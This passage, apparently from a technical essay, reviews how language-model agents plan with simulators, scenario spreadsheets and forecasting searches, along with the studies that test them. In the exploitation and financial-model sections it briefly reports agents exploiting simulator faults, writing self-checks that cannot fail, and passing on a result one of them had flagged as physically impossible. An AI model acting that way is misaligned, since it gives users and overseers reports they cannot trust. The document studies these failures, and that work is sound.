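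Kambhampati says language models need outside critics. A model spends a fixed amount of computation on each token, however hard the question, so he argues that it can't be reasoning in a principled way. In his group's tests, only about 12 per cent of GPT-4's plans worked. Performance fell further when the researchers disguised the names of actions and objects, a change that doesn't affect a classical planner. He concluded that the models were retrieving plans that looked similar to the problem. When GPT-4 criticised its own solutions to map-colouring problems, its results got worse because it rejected correct answers.

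He also thinks that using the model only as a translator, as LLM+P does, wastes its wide knowledge and limits the system to problems that a planner's language can express. Critics are easier to combine, and they can include simulators and people.

Success rose to 82 per cent on block-stacking and 70 per cent on logistics when a plan-checking program served as the critic and gave up to 15 rounds of feedback. It reached only about 10 per cent on block-stacking problems with disguised names, where the critic could reject bad plans but the model rarely proposed a good one.

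### How well models now plan alone

Language models can now plan. Reasoning models write at length before they answer, so they can use more computation on harder problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new planning tasks without any tools. The table shows how many tasks the models solved, compared with Scorpion Maidu, the strongest of three classical planners.

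| Solver | Ordinary names | Names replaced by random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Some block-stacking tasks had hundreds of blocks, and one of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows that it recognised some familiar puzzles despite their random names, so memory may have helped with those. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total with random names than with the original ones. This is strong evidence against the claim that such models only retrieve plans.

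Classical planners still did better in some domains, including Sokoban and routing planetary rovers, and they used far less computing power. But they can time out on large problems. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 96 tasks in a hard set, while Fast Downward solved 20 within its five-minute limit.

Whether a planner still helps depends on the model. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which the language model writes both PDDL files from an English description and corrects them using error messages (*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*). The system raised GPT-5.4's average success on four kinds of planning puzzle from 28 to 98 per cent, but Gemini 3 Flash scored 98 per cent with or without it. GPT-5.4's gain may be inflated, because the smaller GPT-5-mini scored 77 per cent without the system, which suggests that something in the test settings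 held GPT-5.4 back.

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and two other reasoning models on pushing one box along a straight corridor. Accuracy fell once the solution needed more than about 25 moves. The team suspects that the models miscounted squares. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of miscounting at each square, it will get through 25 squares 78 per cent of the time but 100 squares only 37 per cent. Adding a planner and a human-written domain file helped only modestly. The planner can't correct a miscount because the model still has to supply the corridor's length.

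Writing a good plan also doesn't guarantee planning well while acting. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, at least one of them old and small. The best set-up solved 78 per cent of solvable tasks when it wrote out a whole plan, but at most 40 per cent when it acted through tools and a single impossible action ended the attempt. Acting was no harder in principle, because the agents could have fetched the description, planned everything and then carried out the plan. But they changed the world far more often than they checked its state. In both settings, they recognised fewer than 10 per cent of the impossible tasks.

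### Why a list of moves is not enough

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, November 2025) tested a tool that helps with only one part of planning. The task was the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. Four models attempted the same 50 puzzles without running code. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30 per cent on its first attempt and 68 per cent after further attempts with feedback.

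The researchers then gave the models a list of valid moves at each turn and asked for one move. No model solved any puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, which ended the attempt. GPT-5-mini usually continued until the 50-move limit, making about 47 valid moves on average but getting only about six steps closer to the solution.

The list removed illegal moves, which had caused many of the earlier failures. It did not show where each move would lead or how far the resulting position would be from the goal. The model also had to commit to each move, so it couldn't test a sequence of moves before choosing one. The prompt included the previous move but no earlier positions, so a model would have had trouble noticing a longer loop. The zero therefore reflects the design of the test as well as the models' planning. An ordinary search program that records visited positions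 solves any 8-puzzle easily, because the puzzle has only 181,440 reachable positions.

In SimPlan, a system by Hirsch and colleagues, a planning tool lists the legal actions and computes the state each one leads to. A small language model trained for the purpose ranks the actions. A search program keeps a queue of partial plans, extends the most promising one, and ignores any that lead back to a state it has already seen. In their tests, SimPlan clearly outperformed earlier planners built on language models. Agents can also track the search themselves, as in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), where they keep separate files for states still to explore, states visited, dead ends and candidate answers.

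### Whose foresight is it?

Someone who accepts the counterfactual-simulation objection could grant all these successes but deny that the foresight belongs to the agent. In LLM+P, Fast Downward found the plans and a human expert described what every action does. Kambhampati and colleagues say that a simulator can replace a critic, but add that "someone has to write that simulator too". The table shows who did what in each system.

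| System | Listed the actions and wrote the rules | Set the goal | Searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM+P | A human expert | The user | Fast Downward |
| LLM-Modulo | Human experts, with the model's help | The user | The model, with critics rejecting bad plans |
| Code World Models | People in English, then the model in code | The game's rules | Tree search |
| La Malfa's system | People in English, then the model in PDDL | The user | A classical planner |
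| 8-puzzle with a move list | The researchers | The researchers | The model, one move at a time |

The last column gives the objection little support. Fast Downward contains nothing about ferries or soup cans, and tree search contains nothing about Connect Four. Both work on any problem in the right format, so an agent could use them to find a plan that nobody has made before. Supplying the goal doesn't help the objection much either, because the agent still has to foresee which actions would achieve it.

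The objector has a stronger case about the rules. LLM+P needs an expert to write a domain file for each kind of problem, and none will exist for an unprecedented plan. The planner also can't use any action that the file doesn't list. Lehrach's agent depended on people less, because Gemini wrote the programs itself, even for newly invented games. But people still gave it the full rules in English, as they did in La Malfa's experiments. The ARC-AGI-3 agents depended on people least, because they had to work out the rules and the goal by playing.

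## Checking whether the simulator is good enough

An agent that plans with a simulator has to decide whether to trust the simulator's forecast. The usual test is *transition accuracy*, the share of tested steps on which the simulator predicts the next state correctly. Lehrach's backgammon simulator scored almost perfectly on this test, yet the agent that planned with it lost heavily to a tree search that used the true rules.

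An unreliable simulator can be worse than none. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compared several ways of choosing actions in a small simulated task. Looking three steps ahead in a verified program earned 7.5 points, the same as looking ahead in the real environment. A simple rule that never looked ahead earned 5.0, and random actions earned 3.8. Looking two steps ahead with a language model predicting each next state earned 0, though the score may be partly due to replies the software could not read and treated as "no change".

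A high accuracy score can mislead because testers usually collect the tested steps from random play, which is easy to collect and needs no skill. A planner heads for the states it predicts will give the best result, and random play may almost never reach them. An error in those states barely lowers the accuracy score but can decide the outcome. A simulator can also be good enough for planning despite errors that don't affect the plan. *Tycho* (2026), which describes another agent for ARC-AGI-3, reports reliable search in a program that did not reproduce the whole screen.

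### A chess variant with a missing rule

Javier Aguilar Martín measured the effect of such an error in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (July 2026). He followed Lehrach's method, using language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series to write the programs. A program passed if it reproduced every step in its sample of random play, usually 40 games.

He first looked for programs that passed this test but were wrong at positions the planner reached, and found none. In an enlarged tic-tac-toe, a small chess variant and a board game called Trike, each program either failed the test or matched the true game at virtually every position he checked. For ordinary tic-tac-toe, he compared one program with the true game at all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect the search. Forty random games were enough to expose mistakes in programs for small games with complete rules.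 Connect Four was also safe, because every rule he tried adding that strongly affected skilled play also decided at least 12 per cent of random games.

Aguilar Martín therefore built a game in which skilled and random play end differently. It is a chess variant on a five-by-five board, and a player wins by capturing the opponent's general. If both generals survive for 100 moves, the game is normally a draw, but he added a tie-break that gives the win to the player with more pieces. Random players usually lose a general long before move 100, so the tie-break decided only 76 of 3,000 random games (2.5 per cent). It decides about half of the games between competent players.

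A program without the tie-break rule has 100 per cent transition accuracy on any sample in which the rule never decides a game. It was also right about at least 98 per cent of the positions that its own planner visited. But it scored only 0.404 per game against an opponent with the complete rules, counting a draw as half a win, compared with 0.495 when both sides had the complete rules. Each score comes from 2,400 games with equal search budgets. Omitting the rule lowered the score by 0.091 points per game, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.065 to 0.117.

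Aguilar Martín wrote that incomplete program by hand to differ from the true game in only one rule. He also had GPT-5.4-mini write 20 programs from the incomplete rules. Nine passed the test because no game in their samples had ended in a tie-break win. Those nine averaged 0.345. All 20 programs written from the complete rules passed, and they averaged 0.471.

### How much testing is enough

Suppose a random game triggers the missing rule with probability r, which the paper calls the rule's *rarity* (a smaller number means a rarer rule). One test game fails to reveal the rule with probability 1 − r, and N independent games all fail to reveal it with probability (1 − r)^N. If any of them does reveal it, the test rejects the program and no harm follows. If none does, the agent uses the program and pays the cost of playing without the rule. This gives

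expected harm = play cost × (1 − r)^N

The table applies the formula to a play cost of 0.091.

| Chance that a random game triggers the rule | 10 test games | 100 test games | 1,000 test games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 per cent | 0.071 | 0.007 | almost 0 |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.090 | 0.082 | 0.033 |

Reducing the chance of a miss to 5 per cent takes 119 games for the more common rule and about 3,000 for the rarer one.

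The factor (1 − r)^N is proved and is exact as long as the test games are independent random draws. The play cost is measured and depends on the game, the planner and the opponent. Aguilar Martín proves only that it can't exceed the probability that the planner consults the program about a state where the program is wrong. The second row of the table also assumes that the play cost stays the same as the rule becomes rarer. He found some support for this when he moved the end of the game from move 30 to move 100. The share of random games that lasted to the end fell from 44 to 7 per cent, while the share of tree-search games showed no clear change.

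The formula explains when testing fails, but an agent can't use it to certify a simulator, because nobody can tell how rare an unknown missing rule is or how much harm its absence does. A related result doesn't need either number: if a finished program passes N fresh random games, its errors affect at most about 3/N of such games, with 95 per cent confidence. After a hundred games without an error, the bound is about 3 per cent. It applies only to random play, and a planner may meet the errors more often. The tie-break, for example, decided fewer than 3 per cent of random games but came up in half of skilled ones.

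### Showing the model more examples

Testing on positions from skilled play revealed that the chess program was wrong. Aguilar Martín gave the language models 54 real examples of the tie-break and up to 12 rounds of correction, but they still did not work out the rule, and the program's accuracy stalled at 95.9 per cent. When given 120 examples built from artificial positions, the larger model broke parts of the program that had worked, and the program's accuracy fell to 0.4 per cent.

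He then discovered that his software had been cutting off the error messages before they showed the correct result. After he fixed this, all 12 new programs still lacked the tie-break, but nine had no other errors. When the rules included the tie-break in words, the model coded it correctly at once. In a spot check, Claude Sonnet noticed the conflicting positions but kept the draw because it "already matched the specification".

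His follow-up, *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), shows that the failure depends on the kind of rule. It tested GPT-5 models on simulated machines with hidden obstacles, such as a cart on a track with a wall. When the sample included a collision with the wall or a similar stop, the models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. When the obstacle was a region on a flat surface, they succeeded in none of 156 attempts and most often wrote a simple threshold instead. On the samples with the widest coverage, three lines of ordinary curve-fitting code recovered the region every time, so those samples contained enough evidence to find it.

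The ARC-AGI-3 agents, some of which ran on GPT-5.4, also inferred many unwritten rules. They could choose their own experiments, whereas the models in these two studies had to learn from records someone else had collected. An agent that can experiment safely may therefore repair its simulator better than the chess results suggest.

### Beacon

In a game with hidden information, unlike chess, the program must also work out what the other player might be hiding, and an error in that part is even easier to miss. To show this, Aguilar Martín invented a game called Beacon and wrote a faulty program for it by hand.

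Each player in Beacon has a secret type, 0 or 1. On every turn, the player's type determines which of two moves is safe, and the other move loses immediately. Players know their own type, so they always know their safe move. Anyone watching can infer the type from the move. After each player has made eight safe moves, both guess the other's type, and the better guesser wins.

The faulty program infers the opponent's type correctly until the final round, then reverses it. Two random players reach that round only once in 65,536 games on average. In 2,000 random test games, the program made no mistakes in 8,156 checks. A player using it then lost all 1,200 games against a player with the correct program, whereas two players with the correct program always draw. Aguilar Martín proves that the play cost is exactly 0.5 by checking every combination of types and seats. Since 2,000 random games miss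 the fault 97 per cent of the time, the expected harm is 0.97 × 0.5 = 0.485.

A test of transitions alone would miss errors in what a player can see or infer, however large the sample. In a version of tic-tac-toe that hid the centre square, a program written without the hiding rule had perfect transition accuracy but described the players' view correctly only 2 per cent of the time.

### The best of many simulated plans looks too good

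Even a simulator with no missing rules and no overall bias will overrate the plan that a search selects. If each forecast contains random error, the plan with the highest forecast is likely to be one whose error was favourable. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*. In an example by James Smith and Robert Winkler, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the option with the highest estimate appears to be worth 0.85.

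For n plans of equal true value and independent normal errors of standard deviation σ, the average overstatement is

σ × n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below x. The integral adds up the ways one plan can come out on top: its error is x, and the other n − 1 errors all fall below x. The factor n is there because any of the plans could be the winner. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general formula, which yields these values:

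| Plans compared | Average overstatement of the best |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ |

Suppose the reservoir agent simulates 1,000 release schedules, each with a true value of −40, and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 10. The schedule with the highest simulated value will appear to be worth about −8. If the agent also has a familiar option that it knows is worth −20, it will almost always choose the simulated schedule instead, even though that schedule is actually 20 units worse.

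The assumptions make this close to a worst case. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, because the option that looks best is then more likely to be the best. Errors shared across plans also matter less, since an error that raises every forecast equally doesn't change which plan looks best. If the errors of any two plans have a correlation of 0.75, the overstatement halves.

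Running the chosen plan again helps if the error came from chance events inside the simulation, because new random draws are as likely to be unlucky as lucky. It doesn't help if the error is in the simulator's rules, since the second run will repeat it. Researchers often overlook the problem. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined 55 *Management Science* papers that used data to choose a policy. All but two used an estimated model to judge the benefits in a way that exposed them to the winner's curse. Splitting the data, randomising the historical treatments and using accurate models did not remove this bias, even in combination.

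### When the search finds the faults

If a fault in the simulator makes an action look better than it is, a planner that searches thoroughly will tend to find that action. Reinforcement learning researchers call this *model exploitation*. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) warned in *World Models* that an agent trained inside a learned model can find a policy that does well there but fails in reality, usually by visiting states unlike the training data.

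Agents can also exploit faults in hand-built physics engines. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which two teams of agents learned to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The seekers learned to "surf" on boxes to get over the hiders' forts, which the physics should not have allowed. When the designers fixed one fault, the agents found others.

Language models that direct a search can also find designs that score well because of faults in the simulator. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) used a language model to write and improve designs for solar panels, which were scored by a simulator that traced sunlight. The first search found designs about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but their panels floated in mid-air because the simulator had no rule that panels need support.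 After the team added one, the search produced slivers less than a millimetre wide that fell between the simulator's checks for shadows. With both faults fixed, the best design with the same panel area as an earlier human design collected 2.9 per cent more energy.

More searching can make a plan worse. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested planners on neural-network world models. In one task, an agent had to pass through a door between two rooms. The planner tried 300 action sequences in the world model, kept the best 30, generated new ones like them and repeated the process. Its plans worked on 56 per cent of problems after 11 rounds, 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, even though the results predicted by the world model kept improving. The predictions for failed plans also looked much like those for successful ones, so the agent couldn't use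 them to detect failures.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some exploitation is almost always possible. If a planner can choose from a wide enough range of policies, a simulator either ranks them all as reality does or ranks at least one pair the wrong way round. (The proof sets aside cases where every policy has the same value.) A wrong ranking may cost very little, so the paper also works out how far ahead a planner can safely look. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the largest error in the simulator's probabilities for any action in any state. The simulator and reality can't disagree about two policies by more than 1 unit each way if the planner looks no further ahead than roughly

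1 + 1/√δ steps

With an error of 1 percentage point (δ = 0.01), the guarantee covers 11 steps. But δ measures the worst error anywhere, however rarely it comes up. If a program omits a rule whose effect is certain to happen when the rule applies, δ is 1 and the guarantee covers only 2 steps.

Planners often do better than anyone can guarantee. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, but in the other six it failed on at most 8 per cent. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little exploitation in a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, and suggests that planning only a short way ahead and replanning at every step kept the errors small.

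Replanning does not protect an agent that never corrects its simulator. In Aguilar Martín's cart experiment, a small reward lay to the left and a large one to the right, behind a wall. A planner whose simulator lacked the wall drove right, hit it and made the same plan again at every step until time ran out. With the wall in one position, this planner earned 0.02 points on average, against 17.77 for a planner whose simulator included the wall. Only 1.1 per cent of random runs touched the wall in that position, so a test of 40 random runs would miss it 63 per cent of the time.

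### What each remedy needs

The table lists the main remedies, what each requires, and whether an agent could still use it for an unprecedented plan with no trusted reference (a source that reliably gives the right answer).

| Remedy | Requirement | Available for an unprecedented plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Test the states that a planner visits | The right answer at those states | Only for parts the agent can rehearse |
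| Search deliberately for errors | A reference that can answer for any state, and enough computing time | Only for breaches of known laws |
| Complete the specification | A person or document that can supply the missing rule | Partly |
| Check predicted states against planned actions | Records of how the real system responds to actions | Only for actions like those in the records |
| Inspect the winning plan | A reviewer who can recognise an impossible result | Yes |

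The first remedy is very efficient where it is possible. In Beacon, Aguilar Martín replaced one of the 2,000 random test games with a game between competent players who had the true rules, and that game exposed the fault. But both the competent play and the correct answers came from the true game, and an agent that had the true game would not need a simulator.

If an agent tests its simulator only in the states its planner visits, it tends to find errors that make bad actions look good, because the planner chooses those actions. It can miss errors that make good actions look bad. For example, if a reservoir simulator wrongly predicts that opening two gates at once will damage them, the planner will never open two at once, so testing its plans will not reveal the mistake.

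A deliberate search for errors found Beacon's fault after examining 17 positions. The search was easy because every unsafe move in Beacon ends the game, leaving one line of play to follow. In most games the number of positions grows exponentially with depth, and a search that finds no errors doesn't prove the simulator is free of them unless it has covered every position.

Tian and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no reference simulator. A small neural network takes two successive predicted states and infers the actions that would have led from one to the other. If these differ from the planned actions, the planner lowers the plan's score. This raised success in the two-room task from 39 to 76 per cent. But the network learns from records of the real system, so it helps little when the decisive action is unlike any in those records.

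### Without a trusted reference

An unprecedented plan usually contains many familiar parts. The reservoir agent can open each gate on a calm day and compare the flow with its program's forecast, and it can replay past storms. It can't rehearse operating the gates under a record flood. Random tests miss the same kind of situation, where conditions are extreme and several things happen at once. Like Rodionov's agent, the one in *OPINE-World* (2026) stops carrying out a plan at the first wrong prediction and then corrects its program, but the reservoir agent might not see a wrong prediction until the flood itself.

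Searching for breaches of known laws is more promising because the agent can check the simulator against the laws instead of the reference. Water that enters the reservoir must either stay there or leave, so the agent can search for plans in which simulated water appears from nowhere. This would catch many coding mistakes, but not a missing rule whose absence breaks no such law, such as a rule that debris blocks the gates when the river is high enough to carry trees.

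Completing the specification was the most effective remedy in the chess experiments, and it doesn't require a rehearsal. An agent can look for missing rules in engineering manuals, laws and reports of accidents at other dams, and ask the people who operate the gates. A missing rule that someone has written down is therefore a much smaller problem than one that nobody knows. The agent still has to recognise that the rule applies and add it to the program.

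It is always possible to inspect a simulator's output, but how much this helps depends on the fault. Google's coding agent, working with a human expert, noticed the floating panels, which anyone looking at the design could have seen. Inspection won't reveal that a plausible forecast is false. Even an obvious fault may go uncorrected after the agent notices it. Kimi K2.5 wrote that a friction result made no physical sense but reported it anyway.

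An agent might also build several simulators and trust a forecast on which they agree, but the simulators can share an error. In one experiment in the chess study, Aguilar Martín had two GPT-5 models write 120 programs from the incomplete rules, starting with different samples of up to 200 games. All 120 lacked the tie-break, so they would have agreed on a wrong prediction about the end of a long game. Agreement is better evidence when the simulators draw on different information, such as the dam's engineering drawings for one and gauge readings from past floods for another.

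## Building scenario spreadsheets and finding their inputs by search

Many decisions depend on things that no simulation engine covers, such as prices, staffing or the habits of another company. For these, an agent can write down the quantities that matter, connect them with formulas, and calculate the outcome of each option under many combinations of values. Such a *scenario model* fits in a spreadsheet or a short program. It is a simulator whose rules the agent chooses, and those rules usually aren't based on laws of nature.

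### The reservoir as a spreadsheet

In a version of the reservoir example with new figures, lowering the water before a large storm costs $4 million in lost supply, and a flood would cost $100 million. An agent could use six steps to compare lowering the water with holding it.

1. List the variables: the two costs, the water the storm brings, and the room in the reservoir.
2. Link them by formulas. The valley floods if the inflow exceeds the room. An option's total cost is the cost of lowering, if any, plus the damage if there is a flood.
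3. Look up the inputs. Suppose storms of this size bring at least 40 million cubic metres, plus an extra amount that averages 10 million and is usually small but occasionally very large. The reservoir has room for 72.2 million, or 86.1 million after lowering.
4. Draw random values. For each draw, the spreadsheet picks a random number u between 0 and 1 and sets the extra inflow to −10 × ln u, which makes large extras suitably rare.
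5. Compare the options by their average cost over all the draws.
6. Test which inputs matter by changing them one at a time.

The table shows three draws, with water in millions of cubic metres.

| Random number | Extra inflow | Total inflow | Flood if the level stays up? | Flood after lowering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 46.9 | No | No |
| 0.03 | 35.1 | 75.1 | Yes | No |
| 0.005 | 53.0 | 93.0 | Yes | Yes |

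Over many draws, the valley floods 4 per cent of the time if the operator holds the water and 1 per cent if the operator lowers it. The average cost is therefore $4 million for holding and $5 million for lowering, so the agent should recommend holding.

Because large extras follow this curve, the added room divides the chance of a flood by four whatever the minimum inflow is. If p is the chance of a flood without lowering, lowering saves 0.75 × p × $100 million on average. The saving exceeds $4 million only when p is above 5.3 per cent. An agent could calculate p exactly in this small example, but random draws become useful when a dozen uncertain quantities interact and no simple formula gives the answer.

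### Sampling error and wrong assumptions

With N draws, the simulated flood rate has a standard error of

√(p × (1 − p) / N)

At p = 4 per cent, 10,000 draws give a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so the simulated rate will almost always fall between 3.4 and 4.6 per cent, below 5.3. With only 100 draws, the standard error is 2 points, and about one run in five would give an estimate of 6 per cent or more and lead to the wrong decision. Quadrupling the number of draws halves the standard error.

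This precision applies to the spreadsheet's calculation, not to its inputs about the river. Suppose the agent's sources put the minimum inflow between 33 and 49 million cubic metres, so that p could be from 2 to 10 per cent. At 2 per cent, holding is cheaper, costing $2 million compared with $4.5 million for lowering. At 10 per cent, lowering is cheaper, costing $6.5 million compared with $10 million for holding. Extra draws at any one setting make the answer for that setting more precise, but they don't narrow the range of p.

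The agent might average over the whole range, but its decision then depends on which quantity it averages over. If it treats every value of p from 2 to 10 per cent as equally likely, the average is 6 per cent and it should lower the water. If it treats every minimum inflow from 33 to 49 million as equally likely, the average p is 5 per cent and it should hold. Both assumptions are natural ways to express ignorance.

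Changing one input at a time shows where better information would help most.

| Input | Value used | Value at which lowering becomes the better choice | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum inflow | 40 million m³ | 42.9 million m³ | +7% |
| Average extra inflow | 10 million m³ | 11.2 million m³ | +12% |
| Cost of lowering | $4 million | $3 million | −25% |
| Flood damage | $100 million | $133 million | +33% |

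The agent should therefore spend its time on the inflow figures before it refines the damage estimate.

Suppose another company runs a dam upstream and will release 10 million cubic metres during the storm. That raises p from 4 to 10.9 per cent, so holding costs $10.9 million on average and lowering costs $6.7 million. A million draws from the original spreadsheet would still give 4 per cent, with a standard error of 0.02 points. The sensitivity test would miss the release too, because it varies only the inputs already in the spreadsheet. Once the agent adds the upstream dam, the choice depends on whether the chance of a release is above about 19 per cent, so the agent has to predict what the people running that dam will do.

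### How well agents build financial models

The best evidence on whether agents can build such spreadsheets comes from finance. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested about 20 agents on 101 tasks, each requiring a complete financial model built from instructions and raw inputs. The longest would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. The best agent passed 16 per cent of the tasks. To pass, a workbook had to be numerically correct and meet nearly all of up to 125 other criteria, many of them about layout and ease of review. When only numerical correctness counted, the best agent passed 59 per cent of tasks of medium or greater difficulty and 45 per cent of the hard ones.

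Even the numerical standard was strict, because one wrong answer failed the task, and one task asked 130 questions.

Poeltl and colleagues sorted the numerical failures by cause.

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paying a full month's salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgement | 28% | Repaying debt only from cash and leaving an agreed credit line unused |
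| Technical or delivery faults | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
| Errors in building the model | 11% | Recording a tax payment as money received |
| Missing sense checks | 2% | Letting the share of customers who use a product pass 100% |

Misreading and poor judgement caused 85 per cent of the failures among the Claude and GPT agents, compared with 52 per cent among the weaker agents. The stronger models made far fewer mechanical errors but did not misread less or show better judgement. This is a bad sign for scenario models, since choosing their variables requires judgement.

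The agents' own checks often could not fail. On one task, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest values from those years, as any average must. In the reservoir spreadsheet, a check that lowering the water reduces the flood rate would also always pass, because the formulas guarantee that result.

A scenario model also has to recalculate when its inputs change. Only one agent, running Claude Fable 5.1, answered all 130 questions in the long task correctly, and its workbook broke when key inputs changed substantially. *FrontierFinance* (2026) found that two agents drafted financial models about 20 times faster than human analysts but often typed in fixed values where formulas belonged. If the reservoir spreadsheet contained a fixed flood rate of 4 per cent instead of a formula, changing the inflow would not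 change the rate, and the sensitivity test would wrongly suggest that inflow doesn't matter. *MBABench* (2026), the predecessor of Poeltl's benchmark, describes a workbook that looked sound although its main sheet produced more than a hundred error messages.

Agents also overlook facts in files they already have. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested 20 model configurations on 70 requests about professional workbooks. The best, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met every requirement in 38.3 per cent of attempts, and the median was 19.3 per cent. The professionals who wrote the requests started from work that AI models had failed at, so the scores understate how well agents do on ordinary files. In all four failures that the paper examines closely, the answer omitted evidence that was in the file. For example, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had to list the tenancies whose rent would change soon. Its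 list looked complete but left out three that qualified only through a clause recorded on another sheet.

### Searching for the inputs

For a real plan, nobody hands the agent its inputs. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, describe an agent that combines search with a small quantitative model. It chooses a standard model for the question, lists the inputs the model needs, searches for those, and computes a starting probability in code. It then looks for relevant facts outside the model and gives each one a multiplier. If o₀ is the starting odds, the final odds and probability are

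o = o₀ × LR₁ × LR₂ × …, p = o / (1 + o)

Each LR is a likelihood ratio, the probability that the agent would find that fact if the event were going to happen divided by the probability that it would find it if not. In the reservoir case, a starting probability of 4 per cent means odds of 0.042. If the agent finds a notice that the upstream company may release water and gives it a ratio of 2, the odds double and p rises to 7.7 per cent, enough to justify lowering the reservoir. If it also finds that the ground is soaked and gives that a ratio of 1.5, p rises to 11.1 per cent. But if one wet month explains both facts, the agent has counted some of the evidence twice, so Cao's method includes a check for overlap.

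Forecasting tests usually report the *Brier score*, the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. On questions from the prediction market Kalshi, GPT-5.4 scored 0.087 with Cao's method and 0.103 when it searched and weighed the evidence in prose. Using the market price as the forecast gave 0.106. On Polymarket, another prediction market, the method lowered the score from 0.160 to 0.126 for cryptocurrency prices, but only from 0.254 to 0.252 for sport. Standard statistical models exist for asset prices, whereas an unprecedented plan may have no obvious model to start from.

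Search clearly helps. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found it critical for accuracy on a benchmark and in live markets, and Cao and colleagues cite the FutureX test, in which agents that searched beat language models that did not. It is less clear how much the language model contributes. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed, partly because removing the language model from a forecasting system can leave its accuracy unchanged or even improve it.

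The choice of search service can affect forecast accuracy more than the choice of model. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) recorded what four services returned for 150 open prediction-market questions, then had several language models forecast from the recordings. Switching the service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the spread between the models. All the models did worse than the market. Where they trailed it most, public information missing from their evidence explained nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading the evidence did.

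### Leaked answers in tests on past events

Researchers often test forecasting agents on past events because the answers are known. The agent should see only what was public before the event, but search engines' date filters do not ensure this. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's filter on 393 past questions. For 41 per cent of them, at least one returned page directly revealed the answer. Forecasts from leak-free pages had a Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better, and forecasts from pages with serious leaks scored 0.10.

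Leaks happen because a publisher can update a page without changing its date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows an article dated January 2024 that mentions the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. The ranking of results can also leak later information. A search for "October 7" restricted to pages from before 2022 ranks pages about conflict in the Middle East highly, presumably because the date became associated with the Israel-Hamas war in 2023. When Tao and colleagues repeated their searches after the events, with date filters on, the results all but stated the outcome for up to 92 per cent of questions. Their recordings avoid this problem because they made them before the events.

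Leakage can distort scores by more than the differences researchers want to measure. If 40 per cent of questions leaked, a forecaster that scored 0.24 on clean evidence and 0.10 on leaked evidence would appear to score 0.18, a distortion of about 0.06. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported in October 2025 that GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, scored 0.081, a difference of 0.02.

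### Agents against expert forecasters

Forecasts of events that have not yet happened can't benefit from leaked answers. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and that one, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets.

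The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* compares this to a race that one side left two years earlier. The market questions also included the market's price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that none of 527 forecasters, human or AI, had beaten that price after correcting for the number of comparisons. Good scores on those questions are therefore weak evidence of independent foresight.

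The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a fairer comparison by giving the same new questions to bots and to ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score of a team of the ten best bots against the professionals, where zero means equal performance. The score was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The latest difference is far too small to be statistically significant. People still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked everyone individually.

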